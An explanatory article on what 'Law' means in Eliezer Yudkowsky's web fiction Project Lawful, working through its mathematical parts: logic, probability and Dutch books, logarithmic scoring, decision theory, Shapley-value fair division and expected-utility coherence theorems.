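# "Law" in Project Lawful: the idea that sound thinking obeys mathematical laws

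## What "Law" means in Project Lawful

*Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, is collaborative web fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, wrote it with the pseudonymous author lintamande and a few others between 2021 and 2023. Its hero comes from a world where people learn from childhood that logic, probability, consistent preference, choice and cooperation all belong to one body of mathematics, which they call Law. Law defines correct reasoning and correct choice, even when nobody can work out the correct answer exactly. A mind's Lawfulness is how closely its thinking approximates Law.

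### The story

The story is a glowfic, a form of fiction in which authors take turns posting on a forum, each writing for their own characters. Yudkowsky posts as "Iarwain". The story is more than a million words long, and a fair amount of it consists of mathematics lessons.

Keltham, the hero, is a young man from dath ilan, a planet whose civilisation is advanced and unusually well run. The *Project Lawful* page on TV Tropes, a fan guide, describes him as an aspiring "mad investor" who hopes to prove to his civilisation that selfishness has value by getting rich and having about 144 children. He dies in a plane crash and wakes in Golarion, a world of wizards, gods and afterlives. Paizo created Golarion for the role-playing game Pathfinder, and lintamande and another author, apprenticebard, changed it a good deal for glowfic, according to Glowfic Wiki.

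There he meets Carissa Sevar, a wizard from Cheliax, a country whose rulers serve Hell. The Chelish government hides its allegiance from him, gives him a class of students, and tries to extract everything he knows so it can use that knowledge to conquer the world. Keltham believes he has found trading partners and wants to start an industrial revolution. He begins with logic because he thinks general methods of reasoning are more important than anything else he can teach, including recipes for steel or acid.

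### The parts of Law, and why they should hold in another universe

Keltham names the parts of Law early on, in a chapter that readers have titled "Absolute and Timeless Stuff" in the contents list of Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*. Validity covers logic, or which conclusions follow from which premises. Probability covers how strongly to believe things that nobody can prove, and how much new evidence should change those beliefs. Utility covers what makes a set of preferences consistent. He adds "a final great principle", Coordination, which covers agents acting together so that they all get more of what they want than they would separately. He calls its mathematics less beautiful than the others' but important in practice.

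That early list doesn't include Decision, the choice among actions, as a separate item. It comes up after Keltham finishes Utility, when he announces that he will "jump ahead of Decision, to a lesser fragment of Coordination", a line that appears in a reader's index of the lessons, *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*. The full order is therefore Validity, Probability, Utility, Decision, Coordination, but Keltham doesn't follow it strictly. He lectures on evolution and negotiation between Validity and Probability, and gets to the harder mathematics of Decision only after the first lecture on cooperation. Validity comes first partly to serve as an example of Law. When Keltham reaches Probability, he tells the class that the earlier material was mostly there to show them what Law is.

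Keltham comes from another universe and recognizes that much of what he knows may be false in Golarion. He says he is a lot more confident that Validity, Probability and Utility "hold power in Golarion" than that he knows why snowflakes there have sixfold symmetry. On Earth the symmetry comes from the way water molecules bond in ice, but a universe with different physics might form snowflakes another way. The same doubt applies to his chemistry. In the thread *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, he goes over protons, electrons, the periodic table and activation energies with his students. But when the class tries to apply such things with a minor spell, he can only guess that energy is still conserved.

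He trusts Law further than chemistry because the parts of Law are "singled-out mathematical structures". Roughly, this means that a mathematician can write down a few conditions that any sensible answer to some general problem should meet, then prove that only one structure meets them all. The proof depends only on those conditions, not on measurements such as the charge of an electron or the freezing point of water. It therefore works in Golarion exactly as it did in dath ilan, and a Chelish mathematician who started from the same conditions would arrive at the same structure.

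This is a good argument, but its conclusion is slightly narrower than it first seems. It establishes that the theorems are true in Golarion, but someone still has to check by observation whether anything there meets their conditions. That hardly matters for elementary logic, but it matters more for Utility, whose conditions concern what people want and which trades they will accept. Keltham's wording allows for this. He compares two degrees of confidence without claiming certainty about either, speaks of "fragmented shards and overlapping shadows" of the structures at work in the new world, and offers his students a specific reason for strong hope that the lessons will be useful to them.

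### Statutes, customs and the Lawful alignment

Law has nothing to do with legislation. In the thread *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, a student named Tonia privately supposes that dath ilani do odd mathematics puzzles because it is illegal there to set people on fire and they have no other outlet. An aside in the narration explains that "illegal" is not quite the same concept in a society without threats, although most cities would bar anyone who did this, since most cities have residents who don't want to be set on fire. Such a rule depends on who lives in the city and what they want. Keltham covers these matters in a separate, optional lecture on how his civilisation governs itself. In a later lesson, he admits he got ahead of himself even by pricing things in money, because the Law "begins from people wanting things" and money only comes afterwards.

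The story's title plays on a different meaning of "Law". Characters in Pathfinder have an alignment, which places them on one scale from Good to Evil and on another from Lawful to Chaotic. Under the rulebook's entry *Law and Chaos*, a lawful character values consistency, stability and predictability over flexibility, for example by planning each day meticulously, following a set of official or unofficial laws, or keeping strictly to a code of honour. A chaotic character values flexibility, creativity and spontaneity, though this doesn't mean choosing at random. In Golarion, the dead go to an afterlife that matches their alignment: Heaven for the Lawful Good, Axis for the Lawful Neutral, and Hell for the Lawful Evil. Cheliax serves Hell, so it is on the Lawful side too, and the title of the chemistry thread is a joke about what Keltham is unwittingly doing for it.

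Both senses involve consistency. A lawful character in Pathfinder behaves consistently, keeping the same routine and the same code from one day to the next. Law as dath ilan understands it instead requires a person's beliefs and preferences to be consistent with each other. A spontaneous gambler who never plans a day in advance might meet that requirement rather well, while a clerk who obeys every regulation but misjudges every risk would not.

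The story mostly keeps the two meanings of "Law" apart, but its characters run them together. The first book is called *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus* (Asmodeus is the god of Hell), and the "chaos" is Keltham, who knows more Law than anyone around him. Cheliax is Lawful in alignment but lacks mathematics that he considers basic. He remarks to Carissa that her universe has no "explicit math about inexploitable equilibria", meaning arrangements in which nobody can profit at the others' expense by changing their behaviour. From the Chelish side, though, the two kinds of Law look much alike. According to TV Tropes, when Carissa first reads Keltham's mind, she takes the orderliness of his thoughts as a hint of what having less free will would be like. Hell takes free will away from the souls it turns into devils, and what she sees makes her more impatient to go there.

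Keltham makes a joke of his own that puts both senses on a single scale. Shocked at somebody's preferences, he says that there is being chaotic, "and then there's being so chaotic that it violates coherence theorems". (Under a coherence theorem, loosely, an agent who avoids a certain kind of self-defeat fits a certain mathematical description.) The thread title about some dath ilani being more Chaotic than others breaks off at "but", and the missing half is presumably that they all learned the same Law. The two senses therefore merge in puns and in how characters see one another, but the definition Keltham teaches does not depend on that.

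### Law and methods of calculation

The confusion that matters most for the idea itself is mistaking Law for a procedure that a person could follow. Keltham runs into this in class. He asks his students to imagine four people standing in a random order, with a prize of 8 jellychips for whoever is second, and to say how many jellychips each person should expect on average. They immediately answer "two", since each person is second a quarter of the time. Keltham had wanted them to go through all 24 possible orders, of which 6 put any given person second, and compute 6 × 8 ÷ 24, which also gives two. He cannot really object, because teachers in dath ilan have a rule against telling a child who got the correct answer that they should have used the teacher's method. A teacher who wants students to use the longer method must find a problem that requires it.

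He then tells them to distinguish "the Law that defines what the solution is" from any clever way of computing the solution faster. His example is a game with twelve identical tokens, in which any group of eleven or twelve tokens earns 12 jellychips and any smaller group earns nothing. The question is what share each token-holder should fairly get. By Keltham's definition, one takes every order in which the tokens could join the group, notes how much the group's earnings rise when a particular token joins, and averages over all the orders. Twelve tokens have 479,001,600 orders. A given token makes a difference only when it joins eleventh, which happens in 39,916,800 of them, and in those cases it adds 12. The fair share is therefore

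39,916,800 × 12 ÷ 479,001,600 = 1.

Nobody needs to do this by hand, because the tokens are identical, so twelve jellychips among twelve holders comes to one each. The shortcut doesn't work when the tokens contribute different amounts, but the long definition covers both games. Keltham adds that people who already felt that identical tokens deserve identical payouts had an intuition "shadowing" the Law before they knew what it was. Someone who has never had a lesson can still be partly Lawful through such intuitions.

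Yudkowsky had made the same distinction three years before the story began, in the 2018 essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. He was responding to a Twitter exchange in which David Chapman described rationalism as the claim that "one weird trick" guarantees an optimal result. Julia Galef replied that one correct model exists in theory but no single rule can approximate it in practice, and that people look for collections of tricks that bring them closer to it. Yudkowsky thought the two sides were talking past each other. Toolbox thinkers choose methods to suit the context, and when told that an ideal method exists, they tend to hear an instruction to use it everywhere. To prevent this misunderstanding, he separates descriptive truths (how things are), normative ideals (standards to judge by) and prescriptive ideals (advice for someone with limited knowledge, memory and time).

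The essay's main illustration is a maze. In ordinary flat space the triangle inequality holds: for any three points,

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C).

The direct path from A to C is never longer than the path through B. This is a descriptive truth, and it holds even if the walkers don't know which corridor is which or don't care.

The geometry of the maze gives a normative ideal only when combined with a preference. If all that matters is walking less, the shortest path through the maze is the best one. But a party with a wheelchair may do better on a longer route that avoids the stairs, and someone with a bicycle may do better to ride around the outside of the maze to the exit. These circumstances can change which route is best, but not which path through the maze is shortest.

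The wisest advice for someone walking through a maze can differ from the shortest path at a particular turn, without either being mistaken. A walker who cannot remember the way may do well to follow the left-hand rule, which is to keep the left hand on the wall while walking. It works wherever walls connect the entrance to the exit. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully says that the next right turn is on the shortest path. Yudkowsky thinks the walker should still turn left, because someone who departs from the rule just once may end up circling a separate island of walls and never get out.

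The shortest path is still worth keeping in mind even if nobody can find it, because the walker then knows there is room for improvement and can measure it in a way that doesn't depend on any particular method. An app that maps the maze and counts steps is better than the left-hand rule if it yields shorter paths, and anyone can check their length without knowing how the app works. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Carnot cycle, the theoretical heat engine whose efficiency no real heat engine can exceed, whether or not its designer considered the limit. An engineer cannot build a Carnot engine, but can look for where a real engine falls short of it and try to stop heat leaking from the combustion chamber.

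LessWrong's *Law-Thinking*, a wiki entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, compares the relation to that between physics and engineering. One of its examples is Solomonoff induction, a theoretically optimal way of arriving at true beliefs that is impossible to use directly. According to the entry, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, does not by itself make someone a law-thinker. A toolbox-thinker may also use the theorem when it seems to fit, but a law-thinker judges other methods against it as well, even when nobody could carry out the calculation.

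The maze has a finite number of sensible routes, so one of them, or several in a tie, must be the shortest, and everyone agrees on how to measure length. Reasoning has no such obvious measure. For belief, Yudkowsky proposes the expected score of a person's predictions, and says that no way of revising beliefs does better on it than Bayes' theorem. For choice, he relies on the coherence theorems. As he reads them, behaviour that is incoherent in some way always corresponds to a dominated strategy, one that some available alternative beats by the agent's own preferences. He does not extend this to every ideal, and writes that he supposes there is no deeper fact of nature underneath "Fun Theory", his name for the question of what would make a future worth living in.

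## The parts of Law: logic, probability, decision and coordination

Keltham trusts Law because he thinks that a few reasonable conditions single out each part of it. This holds best for dividing a group's earnings, where only one rule satisfies four short conditions, and worst for choosing among actions, where nobody has yet fully stated the theory that Yudkowsky favours.

### Validity

A scene about Intelligence scores shows where Validity ends. Keltham has only just arrived in Golarion, where people have such scores, but he writes down how common the high ones should be. For each person with a score of 18, he expects six or seven with 17, 40 with 16, 200 with 15 and 650 with 14. A student named Asmodia asks how he can know this. She reasons that he would not have had to work the numbers out if he had memorised them, so they must come from mathematics, yet they don't seem like something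 mathematics could settle. Keltham explains that this bothers her because one can coherently imagine a population with other proportions, so the numbers are not a validity, which would have to be true in every possible world. He took them from the bell curve, a fragment of Law that gives very likely conclusions from very few premises.

Logicians define validity in much the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, an argument is valid when no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. An interpretation fixes which things exist and what the words refer to, so it works like a miniature possible world. If it makes a list of axioms true, logicians call it a model of those axioms.

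Nobody can check infinitely many worlds, so people rely on proofs, finite chains of steps that follow fixed rules. A proof system is sound if its proofs never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if every valid argument has a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic has a complete proof system. First-order logic can generalize about individuals, as in "every number has a successor", but not about their properties.

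Lindström's theorem, published by Per Lindström in 1969, goes further. It shows that any logic that can express more than first-order logic lacks compactness, the Löwenheim–Skolem property, or both. A logic is compact if a list of axioms has a model whenever every finite part of the list has one. It has the Löwenheim–Skolem property if every countable list of axioms that has a model has one with only countably many objects. A variant of the theorem replaces compactness with the existence of a mechanical procedure for listing every valid sentence. Gödel's and Lindström's results together are probably the best grounds for treating first-order logic as the Law of Validity.

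Compactness also prevents first-order logic from singling out the natural numbers. Given any first-order axioms that are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, one can add a new name, c, and an endless list of further axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, and so on. Any finite part of the combined axioms has a model, since c can be a large enough ordinary number. By compactness, all the axioms together have a model too, and in that model c is larger than every ordinary number. The original axioms are also true there, so they fail to exclude extra numbers such as c.

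Second-order logic rules out these extra numbers. It can state the principle of induction for every property, so only the ordinary numbers fit the axioms. But it has no complete proof system, so no fixed set of rules can prove everything a person commits to by accepting the axioms. Some mathematicians also object that "every property" has a definite meaning only against a background theory of sets, which is usually first-order.

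The choice between first-order and second-order logic can affect what someone should expect to observe. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in first-order arithmetic and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms can't prove that it will, because they have a strange model in which it halts after one of the extra "numbers" of steps. Second-order arithmetic rules this out. So does first-order set theory, by proving that the arithmetic axioms have a model, although set theory has strange models of its own. Someone who values a complete proof system will prefer first-order logic, but there is a decent case for second-order logic if the aim is to say exactly what the numbers are. It is therefore a bit strong to say that Validity is "singled out", even though every argument that is valid in first-order logic stays valid in second-order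 logic.

Keltham also uses "Validity" more loosely. In *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented*, a set of excerpts from the story, he argues to a student named Pilar that humans are fish, because anything born naturally to two fish must be a fish. The conclusion follows if one adds that humans have fish among their distant ancestors, so the flaw is a bad premise. Yet he tells Pilar that learning to sense something "stretched" in such arguments means taking more Validity into herself. Here Validity means good judgement about arguments, which no completeness theorem covers.

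### Probability

Keltham's exercises in Probability start with simple bookkeeping. Suppose 40% of wizards of a certain rank know the spell Dimension Door, 80% know Dimension Door or Teleport or both, and 30% know both. A student works out how many know Teleport by imagining a hundred wizards. Ten know only Dimension Door and 40 know only Teleport, so with the 30 who know both, 70 know Teleport. The general rule gives the same answer:

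P(Teleport) = P(either) − P(Dimension Door) + P(both) = 80% − 40% + 30% = 70%.

Yudkowsky's older essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a fixed weight of clay. Someone who has to predict whether a light will flash red, green or blue can put more clay on blue only by taking it from red or green. The usual argument that degrees of belief should work this way is that anyone whose beliefs don't is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to them but together guarantee a loss.

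Suppose someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. They would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both for $1.20, exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1. They avoid both losses only if their credences add up to 1. Similar sets of bets, called Dutch books, guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences violate the other axioms of probability. Nobody can build a Dutch book of this kind against credences that obey the axioms.

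The argument assumes that people will buy or sell at the same price. Someone who pays at most 40 cents for either ticket, and sells neither for less than 60, avoids both traps without having a single probability of rain. So the Dutch book argument is strong evidence against inconsistent probabilities, but weaker evidence that a Lawful mind needs an exact probability for everything.

It also concerns beliefs at a single moment. How beliefs should change is a separate matter, and Asmodia runs into it while helping to deceive Keltham. She worries that he will notice people asking the sort of question that is twice as likely if there is a conspiracy against him. If he starts with a probability of 0.1%, she reckons, ten such clues will take it past 100%, and then she realises that this can't be right. She has doubled the probability when she should have doubled the odds. Under Bayes' rule,

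new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false).

A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Ten independent doublings raise the odds to 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%, which would leave Keltham roughly undecided.

The betting argument for Bayes' rule needs a sequence of trades. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the evening forecast will predict rain, and an 80% chance of rain if it does. But they plan to raise their credence only to 60% on hearing such a forecast. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and promises a refund if the forecast is dry. The two also make an even bet in which the customer wins 10 cents if the forecast predicts rain and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. After a dry forecast, the customer gets the refund and is down 10 cents. After a rainy one, they win 10 cents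 but now value the ticket at 60 cents and sell it back at a loss of 20 cents, so they are again down 10 cents.

This argument is less convincing than the first Dutch book. The bookmaker must know the customer's plan in advance, and a customer who foresees the later trades can refuse the first one. Someone with no fixed plan for changing their mind may be unwise, but no bookmaker can be certain of profiting from them.

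Bayes' rule also leaves open where to start. The rule of succession, which appears in *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, illustrates this. After s successes in n trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Nine successes in ten trials give 10/12, or about 83%. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if one starts by treating every underlying success rate as equally likely. Someone whose initial beliefs were as firm as if they had already seen 50 successes and 50 failures would get 60/112, or about 54%, from the same ten trials. Neither person is open to a Dutch book. The rules of probability determine how both should update, and their answers will converge with enough further trials, but the rules don't determine whose initial beliefs were right.

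### Scoring beliefs in "lost 2s"

In *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented*, Keltham tells Pilar that once someone has written down a probability, its "lost 2s" are already fixed, and arguments added afterwards change nothing unless they make the writer erase the number and write another. He doesn't define the term there, but it is almost certainly the base-2 logarithmic score. If someone gave probability p to what actually happened, they lose

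−log₂ p.

Someone who gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one factor of 2, while a probability of 1/4 loses them two and 1/8 loses them three. Someone who puts half their clay on red and a quarter each on green and blue loses one factor of 2 if the light flashes red, and two if it flashes green or blue. Someone who gives zero probability to something that happens loses infinitely many factors of 2.

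The score rewards honesty. If an event has a 75% chance of happening, a forecaster who reports 75% expects to lose about 0.81 of a 2. Reporting 50% raises the expected loss to 1, and reporting 90% raises it to about 0.94. Other scores also reward honesty, including the squared-error score that many forecasting tournaments use. But when there are three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only one that does so while depending solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It also fits Bayes' rule. The conspiracy hypothesis loses one fewer 2 than its rival on each of Asmodia's clues, and ten clues make the factor of 1,024.

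Scoring also supports Bayes' rule, without needing a bookmaker. Someone choosing in advance how to respond to evidence will expect, by their current beliefs, to lose the fewest 2s if they plan to follow the rule. This is a better argument than the sequence of trades, though it still judges the plan by initial beliefs that might be badly wrong.

Keltham offers some help with that problem. A human mind can consider only a few hypotheses, and there are always better ones that a person hasn't thought of. But each hypothesis implies how well it should score. One that gives a 75% chance to each of a hundred events should lose about 81 factors of 2 in total if it is right. If it loses 120, something is wrong with it, even if nobody has an alternative. He says that people don't usually assign a probability to "everything I haven't thought of". They compare the hypotheses they have, and search harder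 for new ones the more confused they are and the worse things are going.

### Decision

Bayes' rule doesn't include what a person wants. But in a lesson on science, Keltham points out that planning an experiment involves wanting to find out the answer and predicting which action will help. Even turning one's head to look at something is an action in this sense. Reasoning therefore depends almost from the start on Decision, the part of Law whose mathematics is least settled.

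A reader commenting on *review planecrash*, a LessWrong review of Project Lawful, points out that the story teaches many of its lessons in decision theory through what happens to the characters rather than through lectures. The dispute behind these lessons is easier to see in a standard puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A selfish traveller is stranded in a desert without a wallet. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for $10 on arrival, and the driver can tell whether a promise to pay is sincere. A traveller who follows causal decision theory picks the action that causes the best results. Once they are in the city, paying would only lose them $10, so they wouldn't pay. The driver can see this in the desert and leaves. The traveller dies, though they would gladly have given up $10 to be rescued.

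The driver doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and the driver judges correctly with probability a. A traveller who would pay can expect a × $999,990, and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − a) × $1,000,000. Paying is the better policy whenever a is above about 0.5000025.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, treats a decision as the output of a fixed function. The traveller's choice in the city and the driver's forecast in the desert both depend on that function, so the traveller asks which output leads to the best results overall. With the output "pay", the traveller survives and loses $10, and with "don't pay", the traveller dies, so the traveller pays even after reaching the city.

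Defenders of causal decision theory can answer that the driver is rewarding people for a disposition to act irrationally later. A causal decision theorist in the desert would sign a binding contract to pay, and the puzzle arises only because it rules such contracts out. Most real travellers would pay anyway, out of gratitude or honour. But Yudkowsky wants a theory that works for any preferences, including selfish ones, and he judges theories by how well their followers do. The disagreement is partly about whether to assess single acts or whole policies, which no theorem about consistency settles.

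Functional decision theory also differs from evidential decision theory, in which you choose the action that would be the best news. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Someone using evidential decision theory may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Someone using functional decision theory smokes if they enjoy it, since their decision has no effect on whether they have the lesion.

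The most serious objection is that the theory is underspecified, which even sympathetic researchers such as Abram Demski acknowledge. To use it, one has to work out what would follow if a function gave a different output than it actually does. But a function's output is a mathematical fact, so this is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 were even. There is no agreed method for answering such questions. It is also unclear when two processes count as running the same function. The case is fairly clear if the driver simulates the traveller's mind in full detail, but not if the driver just notices that liars tend to blush.

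Yudkowsky thinks agents should ignore threats, because giving in encourages more of them, but he also wants agents to be able to deter attacks. Threats and deterrence both take the form "if you do this, I will do something that hurts us both". One natural test is whether the speaker would carry out the punishment if it influenced nobody. A blackmailer fails this test, but so does a shopkeeper who deters theft by promising to spend $1,000 suing anyone who steals a $5 item. The Eisenhower administration warned of massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin, which American officials could call deterrence and Soviet officials could call a threat. There is no agreed mathematical way to show who was right.

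If committing gives an advantage, each side has a reason to commit first, and both may end up committed to incompatible demands. Yudkowsky is convinced that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid mutual destruction, but he hasn't proved it. The lack of a proof matters for the story because dath ilan is supposed to be a society without threats.

### Coordination

Keltham says that if a tyranny arose in dath ilan, people would wait for an obvious moment, such as an eclipse or the end of the year, and all rebel at once. This requires everyone to know the plan and to know that everyone else knows it. It is a sensible answer to one kind of problem, but no single theorem of Coordination covers all the ways agents might act together.

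Some of its mathematics gives surprisingly strong results in special cases. For a lecture labelled "Cooperation 2", *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful* refers readers to a guide to Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a formal system such as arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Given enough time to search, both cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Let P be "both cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. People can't read each other's code, so the result applies to them only loosely.

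Dividing a group's earnings is the clearest case of a problem that has only one answer mathematically. In *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, Keltham gives his students three tokens numbered 2, 3 and 5. A group of tokens earns jellychips equal to the product of its numbers, so all three together earn 30. What is a fair share for the holder of the 5?

A student named Ione first averages the earnings of every group that includes the 5 (5, 10, 15 and 30) and gets 15. The same method gives the 2 a share of 12 and the 3 a share of 13.5, so the three shares total 40.5 jellychips when there are only 30. Asmodia corrects her by going back to Keltham's definition of a fair share and averaging what each token adds across all six orders.

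| Order of joining | The 2 adds | The 3 adds | The 5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 5, 2, 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 |

Economists call this rule the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Keltham lists four conditions that it meets:

- Holders of identical tokens get identical shares.
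- The shares add up to everything the group earned.
- If two games become one, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four. The token game shows why. Alone, the tokens earn 2, 3 and 5. The 2 and 3 together earn 6, which is 1 more than they earn separately. In the same way, the 2 and 5 gain an extra 3 by joining, and the 3 and 5 gain an extra 7. These amounts come to 21, so the remaining 9 must come from having all three together. One can treat each amount as a small game of its own. Tokens outside a small game add nothing to it and get nothing, while those inside are interchangeable and must split it equally. Adding up the small games gives

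- for the 2: 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 7
- for the 3: 3 + 0.5 + 3.5 + 3 = 10
- for the 5: 5 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 3 = 13.

Only one answer satisfies the conditions. The first two conditions are enough to determine the shares in the earlier game where any 11 of 12 identical tokens earn the full 12 jellychips, which is why the shortcut works there.

Someone can still reject a condition. One participant in the lesson points out that splitting everything evenly fails only the last one. A person who thinks that people unable to contribute should still get a share can coherently prefer an even split, and Shapley's theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

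A Dutch book shows people that they are losing by their own standards, whereas the four conditions appeal to a sense of fairness. A fair division can still give some people a profitable reason to leave. In the 11-of-12 game, any eleven holders receive 11 jellychips between them, but could earn 12 by excluding the twelfth holder. No division of the 12 jellychips can prevent this. Every group of eleven would have to receive all 12, leaving nothing for the holder outside it, and since each holder is outside one of the groups, everyone would have to get nothing. "Law" therefore covers at least two kinds of justification. One is that people who break a rule can be exploited, and another is that the rule is fair.

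## Utility and the coherence theorems

Like a Dutch book argument, Keltham's case for Utility is meant to show that people with inconsistent preferences lose things they want. This works quite well in his lecture on trading fruit, but only because he counts a missed gain as a loss. Whether a similar argument supports expected utility in general is still disputed.

### The fruit lecture

Keltham's students have already seen that people who trade need a consistent order among the things they want. He now adds quantities. He asks them to imagine trading apples, bananas and cherries, where more fruit is always better and the value of one more doesn't depend on how many someone already has, perhaps because they are feeding a crowd. Preferring one cherry to two bananas would be odd, he says, but it wouldn't violate Law. He asks what pattern someone's trades must follow to avoid a "dreadful thing",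 and what the dreadful thing is.

Suppose someone will give two apples for a banana, two bananas for a cherry, and two cherries for an apple. They can turn eight apples into four bananas, then two cherries, then one apple. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave someone worse off by their own preferences. Preventing it requires the apple-to-banana and banana-to-cherry exchange rates to determine the apple-to-cherry rate, which gives every fruit a fixed value in cherries.

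A student concludes that anyone without such prices can end up with a single cherry. Keltham's counterexample is a trader who will buy a banana for 11 cherries or sell one for 14, but will do neither at 12 or 13. No single price fits this behaviour, yet nobody can exploit the trader through repeated trades, because the trader gains at least three cherries each time they buy a banana and sell it again.

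The trader does miss opportunities. If somebody offers 13 cherries for a banana and then offers to sell a banana for 12, the trader refuses both offers, although accepting them would leave the trader with a banana and an extra cherry.

Keltham therefore requires that people not let others trade them into a worse position, and not miss trades that would improve it. Together these conditions require a single price. If the most someone will pay for a banana is more than the least they will accept for one, others can repeatedly sell them a banana at the higher figure and buy it back at the lower. If it is less, others can make two offers inside the gap, as with 12 and 13, and the trader will refuse both and miss the difference. The trader avoids both problems only when the two figures are equal, at least if people can trade fractions of a cherry.

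### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. For one apple, they can buy a gamble that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails. Its expected value in apples is

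0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75,

so they should take it.

The best-known argument for choosing this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
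- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, they also prefer a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with higher expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for a temperature scale.

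This is a representation theorem. It shows that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent, and doesn't involve trades or losses. The 11-and-14 trader, for example, doesn't prefer a banana to 12 or 13 cherries, or either number of cherries to a banana. The trader can't be indifferent in both cases, since 12 and 13 cherries would then be equally good. The trader's preferences are therefore incomplete, and by the theorem no utility function represents them. Whether the trader loses anything as a result requires a separate argument, which in Keltham's lecture is the missed cherry.

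### Yudkowsky's argument

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that people whose choices can't be described by expected utility defeat their own purposes. His first example is someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. This strategy is dominated, because keeping the original slice would have saved the penny.

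People who don't waste what they care about must make trade-offs at consistent rates. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the other two, he could save 102 more lives for less money by paying for those instead. If he wastes nothing, his choices will look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from complications when an option costs more than the remaining budget.

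Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, any price in that range is consistent with his choices. The fruit trader's gap is different because the trader received offers at 12 and 13 and refused them.

To bring in chance, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on gambling. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these choices imply

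u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m) and 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m).

Doubling the second inequality gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function fits both.

If a coin must land tails before someone can play for the larger chances, they face the smaller ones. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that starts at the certain million. Before the flip, someone with the usual preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two cents and the switch is where it started.

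*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, replies that people can violate independence without losing the pennies. It relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if people carry out their plans and each choice depends only on what is still possible. Someone who rejects the second assumption can leave the switch on the gamble after tails, because that was the plan. Someone else might foresee that they would move the switch back, and never pay the first penny.

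The drawback of sticking to the plan is having to gamble when a guaranteed million looks better. But Yudkowsky can't easily call this irrational, since under his own functional decision theory, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay even after the rescue.

Finally, he argues that many theorems support the same conclusion. He describes them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure" and says that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. In a footnote he concedes that his own examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. His case therefore depends heavily on the published theorems.

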